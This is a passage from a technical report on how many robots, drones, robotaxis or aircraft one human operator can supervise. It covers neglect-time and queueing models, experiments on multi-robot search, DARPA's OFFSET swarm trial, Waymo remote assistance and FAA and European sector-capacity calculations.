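The Pittsburgh researchers tested the measure with 14 people who had never controlled robots. In each session, participants had eight minutes to use two robots to push a simulated box along a hallway. In one session, they steered two identical robots by hand. In another, they could also set waypoints for the robots to follow. In the third, they again had waypoints, but a less capable model replaced one of the robots. A simple matching task on the same screen measured how much free time people had.

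When operators steered the two robots by hand, they did none of the matching task, so coordination demand was 1 for both robots. Wang, Lewis and Chien cite this in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* as evidence that even two robots can take up all of an operator's attention if their tasks are highly dependent. But the controls mattered as much as the task, because with waypoints both robots could move at the same time, and operators had time to spare even though the robots were pushing the same box.

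The mismatched pair took significantly more of the operator's time than the identical pair. The better robot also had a higher coordination demand when its partner was the weaker model. However, the two robots in the mismatched pair did not differ consistently, because people managed them in different ways. Some sent new waypoints to both robots every time. Others gave the faster robot shorter paths, or gave both the same path and then attended to the one that fell behind.

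One operator's coordination demand fell from 0.17 with identical robots to 0.11 with the mismatched pair. The researchers concluded that this operator had started settling for a good-enough result. A low coordination demand can therefore mean either that the job is easy or that the operator has lowered their standards.

### Searching with two kinds of robot

Most joint tasks require less close coordination than pushing a box. In a second experiment, 19 participants searched simulated damaged buildings with three "explorers", which had laser scanners but no cameras, and three "inspectors", which had only cameras. Participants looked for victims through an inspector's camera but could mark them only in areas an explorer had mapped.

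Each person did three 15-minute sessions. The explorers' scanners had a range of 20 metres in one session and 5 metres in another. In the remaining session, the range was again 5 metres, but each explorer automatically followed an inspector.

Since robots of the same type were interchangeable, an operator could use one explorer constantly and ignore another, which would then seem to have a very long neglect time. To avoid this, the researchers calculated coordination demand for each type of robot and adjusted for uneven use. For example, if an operator attended to the three explorers 6, 6 and 0 times, the researchers counted them as two explorers.

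The researchers expected people to do better when coordination demand was lower, but the results were mixed. Explorers had significantly higher coordination demand with the 20-metre scanner than with the 5-metre one, yet people found more victims. Explorers with the 20-metre scanner opened up more space for the inspectors to search, so people attended to inspectors 2.31 times for each time they attended to an explorer, compared with 1.9 times with the 5-metre scanner. Automatic pairing significantly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand and the total time people spent controlling robots. People also found slightly more victims than with the same scanners and no pairing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

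Counting interactions instead of seconds reverses one of these comparisons. People attended to the explorers more often with the short-range scanner, but for less time each time. If every switch between robots takes several seconds, the short-range explorers may have been more demanding.

### How effort grows with the team

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles, n. They borrow their notation from computer science:

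- **O(1), constant effort:** one order serves the whole group, as when the operator draws a search area on a map.
- **O(n), proportional effort:** the operator handles each vehicle separately, for example by setting its waypoints.
- **O(>n), faster than proportional:** the operator has to fit the vehicles' actions together, as in a synchronized attack.

Suppose an order takes 30 seconds, whether it goes to one vehicle or the whole group. In the most demanding case, the operator also spends 10 seconds coordinating each possible pair of vehicles. Four vehicles form six pairs, which take one minute to coordinate, while twelve form 66 pairs, which take 11 minutes.

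| Vehicles | One order for the group | Each vehicle separately | Each vehicle and every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| 3 | 30 s | 90 s | 120 s |
| 4 | 30 s | 120 s | 180 s |
| 8 | 30 s | 240 s | 520 s |
| 12 | 30 s | 360 s | 1,020 s |

With a neglect time of 90 seconds, the operator has 120 seconds for each round, enough for four vehicles handled separately or three if every pair needs coordination. Increasing neglect time to 900 seconds raises these numbers to 31 and 11. Longer neglect times raise the number of vehicles much less when every pair needs coordination. With one order for the whole group, the operator's time does not limit the number of vehicles at either neglect time.

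Vehicles can depend on one another without every pair needing attention. In a convoy, the operator might only have to coordinate each vehicle with the one in front. At 10 seconds per neighbouring pair, an operator with 930 seconds per round could manage 23 vehicles, compared with 11 if every pair needed coordinating. Because effort grows roughly in proportion to the convoy's length, the fan-out equation would still work with a longer interaction time.

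Sycara and Lewis consider the third class extremely difficult even with few robots, so they focus on the other two. They present the growth curves as a hypothesis. The box-pushing experiment supports the idea that coordination can overwhelm an operator, but it used only two robots, so it could not show how effort grows with team size.

Adding operators also helps less when vehicles depend on one another. Wang, Lewis and Chien point out that if vehicles under different operators have to cooperate, an operator may first have to find out who controls the other vehicle and then agree on a plan with that person.

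A single mission can include more than one class of command. An operator might send a whole group to search an area with one 30-second order, but then need 5 seconds per vehicle to examine its pictures. In a 120-second round, the order leaves 90 seconds, which is enough for 18 vehicles. Examining pictures therefore limits how many vehicles the operator can supervise, even though one order directs them all.

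### Four, eight and twelve robots

*Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, by Lewis and Sycara, describes an experiment to find out whether driving the robots or looking for victims limits the size of a search team. The researchers separated the two tasks and had 45 people each supervise teams of 4, 8 and 12 simulated robots.

The participants formed three groups of 15. One group did the full task, setting waypoints and marking victims on a map. Another only had to explore as much of the building as possible. The third only looked for victims, using the cameras of robots that followed routes recorded from the exploring group. This group could pan and tilt the cameras, and pause a robot to mark a victim. If performance on one part levelled off as it did on the full task, while performance on the other part kept improving, the first part was probably the bottleneck.

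*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) found that performance in the full task improved from four robots to eight and worsened from eight to twelve. Workload rose with every increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) had already reported this pattern and found it consistent with an earlier estimate that people can directly control at most 8 to 12 robots. The experiment tested only three team sizes, so it could not locate the peak precisely, and the peak may have been at six robots or at ten.

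Operators reached their limit in driving the robots before their limit in searching for victims. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) reports that people who both drove 12 robots and searched for victims found half as many victims as people who only searched, but explored about as much of the building as people who only explored.

In a follow-up with the same team sizes, robots took panoramic photographs at chosen points, so the operator could search the pictures later instead of watching live video. The researchers expected this to help with larger teams, but operators found about as many victims and covered about as much ground as with live video. This fits the conclusion that driving was the bottleneck, since the operators still had to direct the robots.

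The experiments do not show how much of the difficulty came from coordination. The robots were largely independent, although operators had to keep them from searching the same rooms. Setting waypoints for 12 robots would take a lot of time even if their paths could never overlap.

### Letting software coordinate the vehicles

If coordination takes up too much of the operator's time, software can do some of it. Wang and Lewis tested this in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR* (urban search and rescue) with 14 people who each supervised three simulated robots in two 20-minute searches. In one search, people directed every robot themselves. In the other, the robots chose their own routes and avoided areas that another robot planned to explore, but the operator could intervene at any time. The researchers also ran the robots without an operator.

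People explored significantly more of the building with cooperating robots than with manually directed ones. They also found somewhat more victims, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Robots without an operator covered just as much ground as cooperating robots with one, but significantly fewer victims came clearly into view of their cameras, so the operator was still useful. The cooperating robots also planned their own paths, which the manually directed ones could not do, so their advantage may owe more to path planning than to cooperation.

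Operators do not always use a team command when they have one. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 11 people direct three robots that had to tag three opponents in a maze, with two robots needed for each tag. People could send the whole team to one place with a single command, but few did. More often, they waited until one robot was following an opponent and then guided a second robot there. More people used the team command when the robots automatically resumed searching and chasing on arrival.

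Giving up control of individual robots can even improve a plan. In another of Goodrich and colleagues' experiments, 30 people planned how three robots should cross dangerous ground and reach their targets at coordinated times. One display let people change one robot's path, and the software then adjusted the other two robots' paths. Other displays let them choose arrival times or levels of risk without editing paths. People who edited paths reported a higher workload and exposed the robots to more risk. Editing paths was faster only when some areas were off limits.

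Automation has a drawback when operators need to know what individual robots are doing. Wang, Lewis and Chien analysed 30 pairs of people who each shared control of 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes. Half the pairs set the waypoints themselves. The other pairs' robots planned their own paths and shared their plans with nearby robots to avoid collisions and repeated searches.

| Average per pair | People set waypoints | Robots planned paths |
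|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored | 639 m² | 730 m² |
| Sightings missed | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 18.6 s | 31.4 s |

Pairs who set waypoints left many robots idle. On average, they gave about eight robots only one set of waypoints and gave another four none, so each person repeatedly directed only about six robots. When the robots planned their own paths, they kept moving and covered more ground, so people found more victims.

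People with self-directed robots also missed more victims who appeared on camera, but victims appeared on their cameras more often. If each victim found counts as one successful sighting, they marked about 19% of sightings, compared with 22% for people who set waypoints, so most of the extra misses came from the greater number of sightings. The longer time they took to mark a victim is better evidence of a drawback to self-directed robots, because it suggests that they had to work out where a robot was after selecting it.

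Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, conclude that automatic path planning may weaken situation awareness. Lewis and Sycara suggest that it may instead change what people are aware of. Across all 60 pairs in the full experiment, including those who divided the robots between them, people whose robots planned their own paths took less time to mark a victim after it first appeared on camera and marked victims' positions more accurately. They may have watched the video more closely and the map less closely than people who had to set waypoints.

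Automatic planning does not necessarily make the work feel easier. Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues (2010), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning*, found significantly better performance but no significant reduction in workload. Operators may have used the time they saved to watch more video.

Intervening can harm performance if the operator does not understand what the team is doing. Wang and Lewis describe an earlier study of simulated firefighting in which human intervention made a cooperating team perform worse, apparently because its plans were too complicated for the operator to follow. In such cases, more attention does not improve performance, contrary to the assumption in the neglect model.

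Software coordination also becomes harder as teams grow. Sycara and Lewis note that systems in which robots negotiate roles become too slow in very large groups because they require so much communication. Large networked teams are still possible. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a field trial in which one user controlled 174 vehicles through an interface designed for commanding the whole group. Swarms that coordinate without a central plan need less communication, because each robot follows simple rules and responds only to its neighbours. But designers largely fix a swarm's behaviour in advance, so the operator can supervise more vehicles but has fewer commands to choose from.

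## How greater vehicle autonomy changes the number

A vehicle that can handle more situations by itself needs its operator less often. If each interaction still takes 30 seconds, increasing neglect time from 90 to 900 seconds raises the fan-out almost in proportion, from four to 31.

Average interaction time rises if the vehicle learns to handle only the easy requests. Suppose nine requests in ten take the operator 20 seconds and the tenth takes 120, for an average of 30. The table shows the effect of new software that takes over either the short requests or the long ones.

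| Requests the operator still gets | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 s | 30 s | 4 |
| Only the easy ones | 100 s | 20 s | 6 |
| Only the hard ones | 900 s | 120 s | 8.5 |

Fan-out roughly doubles when greater autonomy removes the nine easier calls in every ten, because those calls made up only 60% of the operator's work. It rises to six if autonomy removes the one hard call instead.

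Longer calls also mean longer waits. If the times vary randomly, as in the machine-repair queue, an operator with eight vehicles that make only hard requests is busy 79% of the time, the same as with four of the original vehicles. But the average wait is more than three minutes instead of 31 seconds.

The number also rises only if the operator stops returning to vehicles that no longer need it, as Perkins's dissertation found.

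### Nine results side by side

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares published experiments by the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively. The computer did the flying in every experiment, and the paper rates how much of the navigation and mission management the computer also did.

| Vehicles | Navigation | Mission management | Largest number |
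|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aids | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | By consent | Manual | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Manual | By consent | 2 |
| Drones in a study of trust and reliability | By consent or exception | By consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft that propose their own plans | By consent | By consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | By consent | Choice of options, or by consent | 5 |
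| Munitions that search a wide area | Automatic | By consent or exception | 8 |
| Airliners under air traffic control | By exception | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automatic | By consent | 12 |

One operator can supervise one vehicle with manual navigation, four or five with partial automation, and eight to twelve in the case of the Tomahawk operators, who had no routes to manage. Navigation seems to account for most of the second increase, since the Tomahawk operators still had to approve mission decisions, as operators with four or five aircraft did.

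The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The first three rows are versions of a single experiment, so there are only seven independent studies. Other people had designed the experiments, mostly for other purposes. The researchers assigned the levels of automation afterwards and call the ratings approximate. All the experiments were simulations, and expert observers generally decided whether control was "effective".

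The largest numbers also mean different things. The developers of the combat aircraft that propose plans tested teams of four, six and eight before settling on four. For attacks on air defences, a model put the best team size at two to four and predicted much worse performance beyond five, which is the figure given. Missiles and search munitions fly fast and do not come back, which leaves operators little time or fuel to intervene. Their high numbers may therefore be due as much to the short, simple job as to the automation.

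More automation did not always help. In the study with up to four drones, people performed better and understood the situation better under management by consent than under management by exception. Operators of the combat aircraft got used to accepting the automation's proposals, which were usually right, and they attacked more non-targets at higher levels of automation.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

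Field trials have since gone far beyond twelve vehicles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran six exercises in mock towns for a program called OFFSET, in which two industrial teams each built a swarm of small drones and ground robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

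The operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team had prepared a mission plan with several phases, and the commander signaled the start of each. To react to something new, the commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones flew back to the launch area when they had finished. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments, like a quarterback. Although the swarm had one commander, a much larger crew changed the batteries, watched for safety and relayed messages.

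On 16 November, the team set out 91 real vehicles for a group of distinguished visitors. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them went into action, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, bringing the count for the two-hour shift to 103. This count includes every vehicle that took part, not just those working at the same time. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and the number of active vehicles dropped steeply soon after launch because simulated enemies had disabled many. The headline figure of 100 is therefore not comparable with the 8 or 12 in the earlier simulations.

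The other team built the swarm of 174 vehicles described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*.

Adams and colleagues also estimated how hard their two commanders were working. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Neural networks turned 30-second stretches of these data into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. Measuring a fifth component, visual effort, would have required an eye tracker, which did not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. They combined the five components into a score, updated every five seconds, and treated scores of 60 or more as overload.

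Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) reached the overload line. The share was 16% during the 35 minutes when visitors were watching, compared with about 5% for the rest of that shift. Some vehicles were blocking each other's paths because so many had been launched together. The commander would normally have let the vehicles resolve this themselves, but stepped in early to get the swarm moving in front of the visitors. Both commanders said that picking individual vehicles for a job added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything else.

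The 3.1% figure is hard to interpret. Supervising a swarm is largely visual work, but the visual component of the scores could not rise as the display became more crowded, which could make the scores too low. Stress probably inflated them by raising the commanders' heart rates. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. No shift repeated a mission with fewer vehicles, so the trial cannot show how much the last fifty robots contributed. It does show that trained people can direct swarms of this size for hours if they seldom have to deal with vehicles individually.

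### Drones that need a pilot at the end

Group orders do not help when each vehicle needs individual attention at a particular moment. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes such a case, a system that front-line units were using to deliver cargo by November 2026. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly themselves without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes of its mission.

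The ministry does not give the size of the groups or the exact length of the manual phase. If, for example, each drone flew itself for 27 minutes and then needed an operator for three, the fan-out would be 27/3 + 1, or ten. To reach that number, the unit would have to launch a drone every three minutes, so that each arrived just as the operator finished with the previous one.

If the ten drones take off one minute apart instead, they also arrive one minute apart, and the operator falls two minutes further behind with each one. The tenth has to circle for 18 minutes, possibly under fire and on a draining battery. The spacing of the arrivals limits how many drones the operator can handle, even though the operator has nothing to do for the first 27 minutes.

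Making the drones more autonomous in transit does not raise the delivery rate. If they fly themselves for 57 minutes instead of 27, the fan-out doubles to 20, but each delivery still takes three minutes of the operator's time, so the rate stays at 20 an hour. Halving the manual phase to 90 seconds would double the rate.

A schedule this tight also has no room for delays. If a headwind makes one drone two minutes late, every drone after it has to wait two minutes. With launches four minutes apart, the next drone waits one minute and the one after that does not wait, but the operator handles 15 deliveries an hour instead of 20 and is busy 75% of the time.

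The ministry says that multi-drone control doubled one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month, but not how much of the increase came from giving each operator more drones and how much from losing fewer drones to jamming.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi can usually stop and wait for help, so one operator can cover many more vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The website Human Progress says that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three robotaxis and have since loosened the rule. That ratio was a legal minimum, not a measure of how many cars an operator could have handled.

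Waymo's agents answer questions from the cars instead of watching them continuously. A car sends a question when its software has low confidence in how to proceed, and the software can reject the answer.

Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. With 70 agents on duty at all times, the agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars provide more than 400,000 rides and drive more than four million miles. Even if the agents spent all their time answering questions, they would average at most 106 seconds per ride, or 11 seconds per mile.

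The neglect time remains unknown. An agent with 43 cars would be fully occupied if each car needed 30 seconds of help about every 21 minutes, or three minutes of help about every two hours. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, all refused to disclose how often their vehicles need assistance.

The figure of 43 is also not the fan-out of one person if any free agent can answer any car. If calls come at random and agents are busy 80% of the time, about 5% of calls to a shared pool of 70 agents would have to wait, compared with 80% of calls to a lone operator who was equally busy. A large fleet can therefore have more cars per agent than a lone operator could handle with the same delays.

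Waiting is also less dangerous for these vehicles than for a drone over a battlefield. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to its request. Several taxi companies told the senator's office that their cars do something similar when they lose contact.

Motional's figures show how the mix of remote calls changes as the software improves. The company says that in 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle. Better lane changing and avoidance have reduced that share to about 6%. Other kinds of call have therefore gone from about 10% of the total to about 94%. If those calls stayed as frequent, the total number of calls fell by 89%. Motional does not say whether they take longer than the obstacle calls did,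 so its fan-out may have risen by much more or much less than the drop in calls suggests.

### Failures that strike many vehicles at once

Jamming, a network failure or a software fault can stop the whole team together, which neither the fan-out equation nor the queueing models allow for. Rearranging the fan-out equation gives the time until the operator reaches the last vehicle:

(FO − 1) × IT = NT

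If all the vehicles fail at once, an operator with as many as the equation allows needs one full neglect time to reach the last of them. That is 90 seconds for a fleet of four with a 90-second neglect time, and 15 minutes for a fleet of 31 with a 900-second neglect time, where the average wait is 7.5 minutes. The autonomy that lets one person supervise more vehicles in normal conditions therefore makes a general failure last longer. This danger barely shows up in average workload, because restarting all 31 vehicles once a day would take 15.5 minutes, or about 1% of round-the-clock working time.

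On 17 November, the mobile network linking the OFFSET team's vehicles kept failing, and after each restart the team had to restart every vehicle too. The commander's longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came during these failures, as the team switched to just 30 simulated vehicles, and was caused by the faults rather than the size of the swarm.

Later in the shift, with gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, drones of one older model began to fall almost immediately after launch. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, so the commander had to wait for the data to return before ordering the others back. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted the drones beyond a preset limit, after which they stopped correcting themselves. A commander recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, when the positions on the display were at least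 half a minute out of date.

Identical vehicles are especially prone to simultaneous failure. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about simultaneous failure is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. A fleet with several kinds of software would be less likely to fail all at once, but its operator would have to understand how each kind behaves. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* warns that when vehicles depend on one another, a single error or malfunction can snowball through the team.

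One order to the whole group, such as a command to return home, could deal with many stopped vehicles at once, but only if the radio link still works. Designers can make the vehicles less dependent on that link. In Adams's swarm, two neighbouring robots could exchange messages only if both were connected to the base station, which the rival team considered a collision risk. That team's robots passed messages directly to each other.

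Vehicles can also keep working without a communications link. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes robots for a DARPA competition in tunnels and caves, where each team had one human supervisor and radio contact was poor. The robots kept exploring beyond radio range and shared their maps once they reconnected with each other or with relay beacons they had dropped. Losing contact was normal and did not create a request for help. Ukraine's cargo drones likewise keep flying when an enemy jams GPS, but the ministry says they keep their bearings through secure communications, so a failure of those communications could still affect the whole group.

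### When a rare call comes

An operator supervising 31 vehicles, each with a neglect time of 900 seconds, returns to each one about every 15 minutes. By then, the operator may have forgotten what that vehicle was doing. If catching up adds 13 seconds, about the delay seen with self-directed search robots, a 30-second interaction takes 43 seconds and the fan-out falls from 31 to just under 22.

An operator can avoid this delay by approving whatever the vehicle proposes without checking it. Motional's cars, for example, stop, describe the situation and propose a plan, which the operator can approve or replace. The description saves the operator time, but a ready-made plan is also easier to approve unchecked.

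The vehicle may not catch the operator's mistakes either. All seven companies assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The cause of the agent's error remains unclear, and the senator's office asks whether the agent was looking at outdated images or did not know US traffic rules. The car had requested help and received a prompt answer, so a model based on waiting times would have counted the call as a success.

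To keep its agents alert, May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora gives agents on 12-hour shifts breaks away from their desks. Breaks can prevent fatigue, but an agent still starts each call knowing little about what the vehicle was doing a minute earlier.

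## Air traffic control sector capacity

Aviation authorities were limiting the number of aircraft per control position years before anyone wrote the fan-out equation. They divide the airspace into *sectors*, each run by one controller or a small team, and set a limit on the number of aircraft in each. *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity* (Welch, Andrews and colleagues, 2007) points out that the rules for keeping aircraft apart would allow far more traffic in a sector than its controllers can handle. A sector's capacity, like the size of a drone team, is limited mainly by people's time.

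### Schmidt's queue

Welch and colleagues describe a 1978 queueing analysis in which Schmidt modeled the controller as the server and distinguished routine work on each aircraft from resolving conflicts. A conflict occurs when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other.

In simulations with controllers, routine work took 28 seconds per aircraft in high-altitude sectors and 46 seconds in low-altitude sectors with arriving traffic. A conflict took 55 seconds. Controllers reported that a sector was full when they were busy 80% of the time, or 2,880 seconds an hour. At that limit and without conflicts, they could handle 102 aircraft an hour in a high sector or 62 in a low one. Ten conflicts an hour would lower these numbers to 83 and 50.

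The steep rise in delays that Schmidt found between 65% and 75% utilization therefore began before controllers considered the sector full. A planner who relied only on controllers' judgement would have accepted much longer waits than one who monitored the queue.

Controllers do not always take tasks in order of arrival. Crutchfield and Rosenberg (2007), in *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings*, simulated two traffic scenarios and had two former controllers rate the workload as they watched. The models that best explained the ratings used counts of activities weighted by priority, though two raters is a very small sample.

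### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

In 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) established a much simpler calculation for its *Monitor Alert Parameter*, the number of aircraft at which software warns traffic managers that a sector may be overloaded. According to Hanson, Gulding and Afshar's *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter*, the calculation allowed 36 seconds of a controller's time for each aircraft. The FAA divided the average time an aircraft spent in the sector by 36 seconds, so an average crossing of nine minutes gave 15 aircraft.

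The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) gave the results in a table but did not mention the 36 seconds. A three-minute crossing gave a value of 5 aircraft, six minutes gave 10 and eleven gave 18. Twelve minutes would have given 20, but the table stopped at 18. Control centers could raise or lower the value by three, or by more if the traffic managers and the controllers' representatives agreed.

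The calculation has the same form as the fan-out equation. If an aircraft needs attention for IT seconds of its crossing and none for the remaining NT seconds, dividing the crossing time by IT gives NT/IT + 1. For a nine-minute crossing that needs 36 seconds of attention, this is 504/36 + 1, or 15 aircraft.

Taken literally, the rule leaves controllers no free time. With 15 aircraft on nine-minute crossings, a new one enters every 36 seconds and needs 36 seconds of work. Welch's *En Route Sector Capacity Model* (2015) instead assumes that controllers can be busy 80% of the time. Welch uses the strictest ratio in the table, 18 aircraft for a twelve-minute crossing, and gets 32 seconds of work per aircraft.

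The 2014 order advised managers to restrict traffic mainly when it would stay at or above the limit for more than about five minutes. Traffic was allowed to exceed the limit, which triggered a review but did not close the sector. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes software that predicts a sector's traffic minute by minute and issues alerts for 15-minute intervals. According to Hanson and colleagues, the usual responses are to accept a brief peak, split the sector or assign another controller. If these are not enough, managers can space the aircraft farther apart, reroute them, hold them in the air or delay them on the ground.

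### How conflicts lower the limit

The 36-second rule assumes that each additional aircraft adds the same amount of work. Welch and colleagues' 2007 model, developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with NASA, drops that assumption. It adds up the share of time that controllers spend on four kinds of work:

- *Background work*, such as setting up displays, takes 10% of their time however many aircraft are present.
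- *Transition work*, such as accepting an aircraft and making first contact, takes 15 seconds per crossing.
- *Recurring work*, such as scanning the traffic, takes 2 seconds per aircraft every five minutes.
- *Conflict work* takes 50 seconds per conflict.

If N is the average number of aircraft in a sector, the total share is

G = G_b + τ_t N/T + τ_r N/P + τ_c B N(N + 1)/Q

Here G_b is the background share, and τ_t, τ_r and τ_c are the times for the other three kinds of task. T is the crossing time, P is the five-minute interval between recurring tasks, and Q is the sector's volume. B is a constant that depends on how close aircraft may come and how fast they approach each other.

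The conflict term grows roughly with the square of traffic because conflicts involve pairs. Each aircraft has a protected zone extending 7 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet above and below it. As the aircraft moves relative to the others, this zone sweeps through part of the sector. Doubling the number of aircraft doubles both the number of moving zones and the number of other aircraft each zone meets, so the number of conflicts roughly quadruples. The 1 in N + 1 allows for random variation in the number of aircraft.

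Welch and colleagues' example is a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that takes 20 minutes to cross, with aircraft approaching each other at an average of 440 knots. Their formula gives these shares of the controllers' time:

| Aircraft | Background | Transition | Recurring | Conflicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 12 | 10% | 15% | 8% | 22% | 55% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 11% | 38% | 79% |
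| 20 | 10% | 25% | 13% | 59% | 107% |

With a limit of 80%, the sector can handle 16 aircraft. If conflicts took no time, it could handle 36.

Capacity also depends on the sector's shape. A square sector of this volume can handle about 13 aircraft, while one four times as long as it is wide can handle 16, because aircraft flying along its length stay longer, so controllers manage fewer arrivals and departures.

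### Calculated limits and observed peaks

Welch and colleagues compared their calculated limits with traffic during the busiest five minutes in each of 455 sectors, mostly in the northeastern United States, over three clear weekdays. Traffic exceeded the limit in only ten sectors, and by more than two aircraft in two of them. The largest error was for Toronto, where controllers handled 18 aircraft, eight above the limit. That sector includes the airport, so many aircraft fly slowly and stay in it longer than assumed in the model.

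The match is weaker evidence than it appears. The average peak was only nine aircraft, and many sectors never had enough traffic to test their limits. The researchers had also adjusted some task times to fit these same peaks.

Welch's 2015 study used 8,922 daily peak aircraft counts from the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of 20 US control centers. Under a version of the FAA's rule, 88% of the peaks were below the limit, and the rest reached or exceeded it. Raising every limit by three aircraft put 97% of the peaks below the limit.

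Even these peaks do not show the most aircraft that controllers could handle, because traffic managers were using the FAA's limits at the time, which kept some peaks down. The highest counts were also brief. At the New York center on one busy day, few peaks above 13 aircraft lasted more than two minutes. Welch, Andrews and Post (2010) found in *Validation of En Route Capacity Model with Peak Counts* that at most control centers, the capacity sectors achieved differed significantly from the potential estimated from national data.

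The 2015 study also reversed the earlier finding that conflicts create the most work for controllers. In its best fit, handing an aircraft into and out of a sector took only 3.2 seconds, but recurring work took 17 seconds per aircraft every ten minutes. For 16 aircraft in level flight in the sector described above, conflicts would take 12% of the controllers' time instead of 38%, and recurring work would take 45% instead of 11%. Conflicts remained the largest source of work only in very small sectors close to capacity.

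The limit changes much less. With the 2015 figures, that sector could handle about 20 aircraft if all flew level, and about 16 if all were climbing or descending. Models that describe the work very differently can therefore produce similar limits, so a limit that matches observed peaks is weak evidence about which task a designer should automate. The FAA's rule would point to handovers, the 2007 model to conflicts, and the 2015 model to monitoring and spacing.

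### Adding up task times in Europe

European researchers have estimated capacity with RAMS, a simulator from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. RAMS assigns a duration to each type of controller task, and analysts add up the time the controller spends on the tasks generated by the simulated traffic. The sector is overloaded when the total exceeds a fixed share of the hour. Welch and colleagues cite European RAMS research that puts this limit closer to 70%, or 42 minutes, than to Schmidt's 80%. In their own example, a 70% limit would lower the capacity from 16 aircraft to 14.

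A table from the international controllers' federation, IFATCA (2024), shows how task times add up for one departure under visual flight rules, in which the pilot navigates and avoids other aircraft largely by sight. The flight took 60 seconds of work at one control position, 88 at another and 94 at the position responsible for coordination, including 50 seconds spent looking up information. If each controller can be busy for 42 minutes an hour, the coordinator reaches the limit first, at 26 departures an hour. Cutting radio calls at the other two positions would not raise that limit.

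Many sector capacity figures count entries per hour instead of aircraft present at once. The entry rate multiplied by the crossing time gives the average number present, so 40 entries an hour with a 15-minute crossing means an average of ten aircraft in the sector. Welch and colleagues describe a study by Majumdar that put the capacity of one busy European sector at 54 level flights per controller per hour, based on controllers' own estimates. Spread over 42 minutes of work, that is 47 seconds per flight. The FAA's figure of 36 seconds per flight would allow 100 flights an hour, but it applies only during a peak and to a sector that may have more than one controller.

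### What a simple count leaves out

Two sectors with the same number of aircraft can require very different amounts of work. Controllers consistently name climbing and descending aircraft as a major source of workload, because they can't be sure how fast the aircraft will climb or when they will level off. Welch's 2015 model supports this view, with recurring work rising by 44% if every aircraft in a sector changes altitude by more than 2,000 feet.

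Storms reduce a sector's capacity by squeezing aircraft into less airspace, which causes more conflicts, and by forcing some aircraft to reroute, which adds recurring work (Cho, Welch and Underhill, 2011, *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather*). In the 2007 example, losing half of the airspace would lower the limit from 16 aircraft to 12 even without any rerouting.

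Local managers had been correcting the FAA's calculation for such differences. Hanson and colleagues compared the calculated limits with the published ones at the Miami center, using traffic from one week in October 2015. The last column is the average crossing time divided by the published limit.

| Sector | Average crossing | Calculated limit | Published limit | Crossing time per permitted aircraft |
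|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 min | 18 | 10 | 93 s |
| 4 | 9.9 min | 16.5 | 14 | 43 s |
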